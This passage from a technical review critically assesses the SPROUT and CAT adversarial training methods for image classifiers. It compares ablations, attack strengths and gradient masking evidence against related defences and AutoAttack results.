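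The rows are also hard to compare, because different groups tested their networks with different attacks. MMA's 47.18% is the share of images its network classified correctly under all 320 attacks, some of them built against other networks, while CAT's figure comes from 20-step PGD with random restarts. TRADES, which has 56.40% in the table, scored 52.92% in the 320-attack test. The introduction cites a C&W figure for IAAT as the best earlier result, but IAAT's inventors tested their method with PGD and reported no C&W result.

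### The ablation

Cheng and colleagues then tested CAT's two ingredients separately, on VGG-16:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| With softened labels only | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| With a budget per image only | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| CAT (both) | 84.22% | 75.54% |

The two changes add 6.4 and 2.0 points of robust accuracy when used separately, and 38.9 points when used together. The paper presents this as the benefit of combining them but does not explain why the combined gain is over four times the sum of the separate gains.

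The jump is odd because CAT should be close to the second row for many images. Once an image has reached the cap, CAT attacks it about as strongly as standard training does and, if $c$ was the same in both tests, softens its label by the same amount. The extra 32 points would then have to come from the images below the cap, which CAT attacks less strongly. Alternatively, the combination may make PGD less effective without making the network more robust to the same degree. The ablation doesn't show which explanation is right because it uses only PGD, and CAT's accuracy on VGG-16 was 24 points lower under C&W than under PGD.

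### Cost

Cheng's group says CAT adds negligible overhead. They give no timings, but the algorithm supports the claim. A single attack on each image both tests its perturbation size and provides the training example, so CAT needs ten attack steps and one weight update, the same as adversarial training with a ten-step attack. It adds only one stored number per image and a random draw for the label.

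CAT uses little compute only in comparison with other adversarial training. Each update still needs eleven forward and backward passes, so CAT has none of SPROUT's compute savings.

### Other ways to vary the attack

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gave each image its own perturbation size before CAT did. It estimated each image's margin, or distance from the decision boundary, by running PGD and then searching along the resulting direction for the point where the network's prediction changes. It then trained the network on the image at that point. At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, the resulting network was about as robust as a standard one (47.2% against 46.5%), but at 16/255 it was more robust (18.9% against 12.3%). *MMA Training* also measured margins in a separate test that limited the overall size of the change, which the CAT paper did not do. After standard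 training, 37.8% of a sample of training images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (IAAT), used a rule closer to CAT's. For each image, they first try a slightly larger budget than last time, then the old one, and use a smaller one if both attacks succeed. Each image's budget moves only a tenth of the way towards the new value, and the average ends up at about 11/255. On a Wide ResNet, this raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 91.3%, but accuracy under 1,000-step PGD rose only from 44.8% to 46.5%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose by 12 points, but robustness at the largest budget, 16/255, fell by 13 points. These results agree with CAT's ablation, where separate budgets alone mostly improved clean accuracy.

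Cheng and colleagues describe IAAT and MMA as special cases of CAT without softened labels, but this is only loosely true. IAAT can lower a budget gradually and starts with a warm-up period at a fixed budget, and MMA adds a loss on clean images. Both also train on the unaltered version of any image that the network already misclassifies.

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) groups CAT with Friendly Adversarial Training, which ends an attack early once it has found a suitable misclassified example, and with a method that weights each image by the number of attack steps needed to fool the network. In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to choose the attack's budget, step size and number of steps for each image. This raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.2% to at most 54.3% and increased training time from 261 to 365 minutes.

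A simpler option is to give all images the same budget and raise it during training. Ding and colleagues found that this made training work at 24/255, where a network trained with a fixed budget had done no better than chance. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) combined a rising budget with only two attack steps. Its ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, scored 49.8% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning and includes one that works without gradients. This was a point higher than with ten-step PGD training, and each epoch took about half as long.

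Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) used CAT outside image recognition. In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, they applied the 2020 rule to a network that identifies types of radio signal. They limited the total power of the change instead of its size at each point, and added a second classifier that rejects doubtful signals. They tested the defense against attacks designed with full knowledge of both parts.

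*SORA*, a recent method, adapts the step size of a one-step attack but not the budget. At 8/255 it scored 48.6% under ten-step PGD, the same as a simpler one-step method. The recent method most similar to CAT is the one Zhao and colleagues built on their experiment with confidence groups. Like CAT, it adjusts both the budget and the label for each image, with budgets ranging from 4/255 for images with the lowest confidence to 12/255 for those with the highest. On CIFAR-10 it reached 59.3% under 50-step PGD, four points more than the method it builds on, but both scored 48.1% under AutoAttack.

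## Whether the reported robustness survives stronger tests

Cheng's group measured the robustness of SPROUT and CAT mostly with PGD and C&W. Both attacks follow the network's gradients. If those gradients mislead the attack, a problem called gradient masking, the network can look more robust than it is.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven defences from the ICLR 2018 conference relied on gradient masking. They developed attacks that got around the masking and listed warning signs of it, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attacker who cannot see inside the network beating one who can. Some defences mask gradients by accident, and softened labels, which SPROUT and CAT both use, can have this effect.

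### How softened labels can stall an attack

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the cross-entropy loss in terms of score gaps. Let $M_i$ be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for class $i$. With $K$ classes and a smoothing weight of $\alpha$, the loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \neq t} M_i \;+\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

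where $t$ is the correct class. The logarithm is the ordinary loss without smoothing. It keeps falling as the gaps widen, so ordinary training always rewards wider gaps. The term in front of it rises with the gaps and pulls them back. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the two terms balance when the correct class leads each of the others by about 4.5. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they balance at a lead of only 0.75. In the networks that Fu's group trained, scores ran from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from about −0.08 to 0.7 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

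Smaller gaps alone would not stop PGD, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. If smoothing only divided every score by 20, PGD with the C&W loss would take the same steps and fool the network just as often. So smoothing must also change the direction of the gradients, and Fu and colleagues write that they did not find out why.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that label smoothing flattens the loss only in a small neighbourhood of the training images, so an attack that starts there gets stuck before it reaches the adversarial examples further out. This is plausible, but the paper's proof sketch assumes that smoothing always weakens the gradients during training, which is false when the network is much more confident than the softened label.

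### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

To see how far the effect goes, Fu's group trained a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images with $\alpha = 0.9$. The label for a picture of a cat then has 0.19 on "cat" and 0.09 on each other class. They chose this value because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD, though the effect was already marked above 0.3. They then attacked the network with a budget of 8/255, alongside two adversarially trained ones:

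| Attack | Label smoothing only | Standard adversarial | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| One step | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% | 55.89% |
| PGD with C&W loss, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| One wrong class at a time, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
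| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Varied starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

The network trained on softened labels has almost no robustness, because an attack that starts from deliberately varied points fools it on nearly every image. Auto-PGD, a component of AutoAttack that chooses its own step sizes, does almost as well. These two attacks take less than four points off the 10-step PGD results of the adversarially trained networks. Under 20-step PGD, however, the network trained on softened labels appears about 20 points more robust than either adversarially trained network, and switching to the C&W loss hardly changes this.

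The one-step attack beats the 20-step one here, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The 10-step attack also beats the 20-step one. Fu's group halved the step size whenever they doubled the number of steps, and they suggest that larger steps help an attack escape from a wrong direction. The starting point mattered in the original C&W attack too, which cut the network's accuracy to 8.5% when it started from a black image, but only to 37.8% when it started from the image under attack.

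Naseer and colleagues tested smoothing within adversarial training by training a ResNet-18 on one-step adversarial examples, with a large random step before each attack. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to zero. With a smoothing weight of 0.75, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. When they trained on ten-step attacks instead, the masking was much weaker.

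CAT also trains on ten-step attacks, which counts in its favour, although it starts with very small budgets and keeps them small for hard images. Its smoothing weight is at most 0.31, around the level where Fu's group began to see a marked effect. SPROUT is more like the networks that showed strong masking. It combines random noise with softened labels and never trains on an attack. The amount of softening depends on $\beta$, which has no upper limit.

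### SPROUT's ablation and restarts

Cheng and colleagues tested every combination of SPROUT's parts on VGG-16, with a budget of 0.03:

| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label smoothing | 15.36% | 5.12% |
| Learned labels | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Mixup | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Mixup and learned labels | 17.53% | 7.97% |
| Noise and Mixup | 41.88% | 40.29% |
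| Noise and learned labels | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| SPROUT (all three) | 62.64% | 58.93% |

With learned labels alone, two thirds of the images classified correctly under a 20-step attack were misclassified under a 100-step attack. The proportion was the same with uniform smoothing. So the shorter attack badly overstates the robustness of networks trained only on softened labels, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Learned labels were the most effective single part of the method at 20 steps, as Cheng's group concluded, but at 100 steps they were only as effective as plain Gaussian noise.

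SPROUT's accuracy is far above the sum of what its three parts achieve separately, though Cheng and colleagues also write that the two are close and that the gains are therefore complementary. The parts add up to 42.8% at 20 steps and 19.3% at 100, while SPROUT scores 62.6% and 58.9%. Adding Mixup to learned labels even lowers accuracy. As further evidence, the group compared the gradients of networks trained with each part and found average cosine similarities of 0.10 or less, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They don't report the similarity between two networks trained the same way, so it's hard to tell whether 0.10 is unusually low.

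The full method loses only 3.7 points between 20 and 100 PGD steps, and the two pairs that include noise lose even less. Noise may make the network truly more robust, or it may smooth the loss so much that PGD settles early on a point far from the worst. Noise and Mixup together score 40.3%, four points more than standard adversarial training on the same network, even though both are ordinary ways of varying the training images and neither involves a search for harmful changes. Real robustness from these two alone would be a more surprising discovery than SPROUT itself, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

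Repeated attacks from different random starting points also affected SPROUT more than the other defences. On the Wide ResNet, increasing the number of starts from one to ten lowered SPROUT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 64.6% to 61.0%. Standard adversarial training lost 0.7 points and TRADES lost 0.3. A much greater sensitivity to the starting point showed that the network trained on softened labels was less robust than it had appeared.

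The paper gives two results for a stronger version of this test, with ten starts of 100 steps each. SPROUT scores 64.32% in the main table and 61.18% in the appendix. The appendix figure is more believable, because ten starts of only 20 steps had already reduced accuracy to 61.0%. The main table also shows standard adversarial training on VGG-16 scoring slightly higher against ten starts (36.8%) than against one (36.3%). That should hardly happen if an image counts as robust only when all ten attacks fail, so the group may have averaged over the starts in that table. In any case, SPROUT's robust accuracy on the Wide ResNet is at most 61%, not the 66% in the headline comparison.

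### CAT under different attacks

The 2022 version of the CAT paper has the widest range of attacks in either project. Cheng and colleagues ran them on VGG-16 with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Standard adversarial | TRADES | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.32% | 84.85% | 85.44% |
| DeepFool | 44.65% | 48.37% | 70.19% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 36.36% | 38.81% | 75.54% |
| C&W, 100 steps | 37.89% | 39.49% | 51.81% |
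| PGD, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts | 36.12% | 37.95% | 75.17% |
| C&W, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts | 36.8% | 38.94% | 50.08% |

PGD is slightly stronger than C&W against both older defences, but against CAT, C&W is stronger by 24 points, or 25 with restarts. DeepFool, an older attack that treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it, also beats PGD against CAT, though it is eight to ten points weaker than PGD against the older defences. PGD therefore misses many adversarial examples that fool CAT, and the 75% figure is at least 25 points too high.

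This also helps to explain the odd jump in CAT's ablation, where softened labels and separate budgets gained far more together than on their own. Much of that apparent gain probably came from a weakness in the attack. Under the longest C&W attack, CAT leads standard adversarial training by 13 points, which would still be a very good result if no other attack reduces it further.

Cheng and colleagues added the mixed loss to make CAT more robust to C&W, and on the Wide ResNet it brought accuracy under C&W to within two points of accuracy under PGD. But training on the C&W loss may only have made the network harder to attack with that loss. The network in Fu and colleagues' study also scored almost the same under both losses, yet it had no real robustness. The 2022 paper does not state which loss the VGG-16 network used.

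The 2020 preprint contains another warning sign. Cheng and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 0.07, more than twice the usual budget, and remarked that the accuracy curve "becomes quite flat" as the budget grows. Even a truly robust network should keep losing accuracy, since a large enough change can turn any picture into any other. The flat curve suggests that the attack cannot use the larger budget.

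In an appendix, the group tested SPROUT against PGD with the C&W loss in place of its usual loss. SPROUT did slightly worse than the other defences at small budgets and much better at budgets of 0.03 and above. So SPROUT does not show the weakness that CAT shows on VGG-16, although its accuracy falls unusually slowly as the attack gets stronger.

### The checks in Cheng's papers

Cheng's group knew about gradient masking. Both papers cite Athalye and colleagues and include several checks against it.

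The attacks may have stopped too early. The group ran PGD on SPROUT's Wide ResNet for up to 500 steps and found that accuracy was stable after 100. CAT's accuracy on VGG-16 fell by about two points between 10 and 500 steps. The group also kept the step size at a fifth of the budget regardless of the number of steps, which is a stronger test than Fu and colleagues' shrinking steps. These checks make it unlikely that running the same attack for longer would change much, but they don't rule out that the attack is heading in the wrong direction. In CAT's own results, 20 restarts of 1,000 steps took 0.4 points off its accuracy under PGD, while a different loss took off 24.

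Both papers also plot the loss around an image. One axis follows the sign of the gradient and the other a random direction, and the surfaces for SPROUT and CAT look lower and smoother than those of the other defences. Cheng and colleagues call this "strong evidence" of robustness. The plots are evidence against a jagged surface, which can make gradients useless. But Naseer and colleagues also expect a smooth surface near the original image when softened labels mask the gradients. The plots cover only two of 3,072 directions, and one of them depends on the gradient, whose reliability is in doubt.

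The most useful check is the transfer attack. The group generated 10,000 adversarial examples against ordinary networks and showed them to the defended ones, so the defended network's gradients played no part:

| Training method | VGG-16 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 79.13% | 85.84% |
| TRADES | 83.53% | 83.90% |
| SPROUT | 86.28% | 89.1% |
| CAT | 86.58% | 88.66% |

In Fu and colleagues' version of this test, the network trained only on softened labels scored 8.15%. SPROUT and CAT clearly do something that label smoothing alone does not. They also don't show the warning sign of an outside attack succeeding more often than one with full access to the network.

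Passing this test is weak evidence that a network is robust, though. Standard adversarial training lost less than two points to transferred examples on the Wide ResNet, but more than 40 points to a direct PGD attack. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network transfer poorly to a network that has learned quite different features. SPROUT's lead also comes from its higher clean accuracy. It lost 2.9 points to the transferred examples on VGG-16, about twice as much as either adversarially trained network. CAT's 86.58% on VGG-16 is higher than the 85.44% the 2022 paper gives for unaltered images, perhaps because the two figures come from different training runs. The transfer results are the same in the 2020 preprint.

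Naseer and colleagues studied two other defences that use heavy label smoothing and found that they generally passed Athalye and colleagues' tests. Both still lost a lot of accuracy to a new attack, which uses a second network without masked gradients to guide changes to the input that fool the defended network. Ordinary transfer attacks are weaker because their examples are tailored to the second network instead of the defended one.

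### AutoAttack and attacks without gradients

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Neither of Cheng's papers reports an AutoAttack result. The CAT preprint came out a month before AutoAttack, but the SPROUT preprint came out nine months after AutoAttack and the revised CAT paper more than two years after it.

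Neither paper reports a gradient-free attack either. This is surprising, because Cheng had helped develop one, Sign-OPT, published at ICLR 2020 with Chen, Liu, Hsieh and others. Sign-OPT uses only the class that a network predicts to search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, so masked gradients don't affect it. The CAT preprint cites it as an attack that a good defence has to face, but the group did not run it. Sign-OPT takes many queries per image, but a few hundred test images would have been enough for a useful check. The papers also don't report a one-step attack, which would have taken almost no computation and which revealed the masking in Fu and colleagues' network.

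RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, it accepts only networks that generally have usable gradients and that classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. SPROUT and CAT should qualify, because both change only the training. RobustBench also invites attacks adapted to a particular defence, since a network can do well against AutoAttack and still fail against those. Any AutoAttack results for SPROUT or Cheng's CAT are not well known. An unrelated method with the same abbreviation has AutoAttack results, so a figure for "CAT" may belong to that method.

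Even without such a test, there are reasons to expect much lower figures. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on a Wide ResNet, standard adversarial training reached 49% accuracy under Auto-PGD and TRADES reached 53%, so CAT's 73% would be a lead of at least 20 points. Improvements of that size are rare. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points to benchmarks in which most proposed improvements on adversarial training helped less than stopping training early. Zhao and colleagues' method, the recent one most similar to CAT, showed no improvement under AutoAttack.
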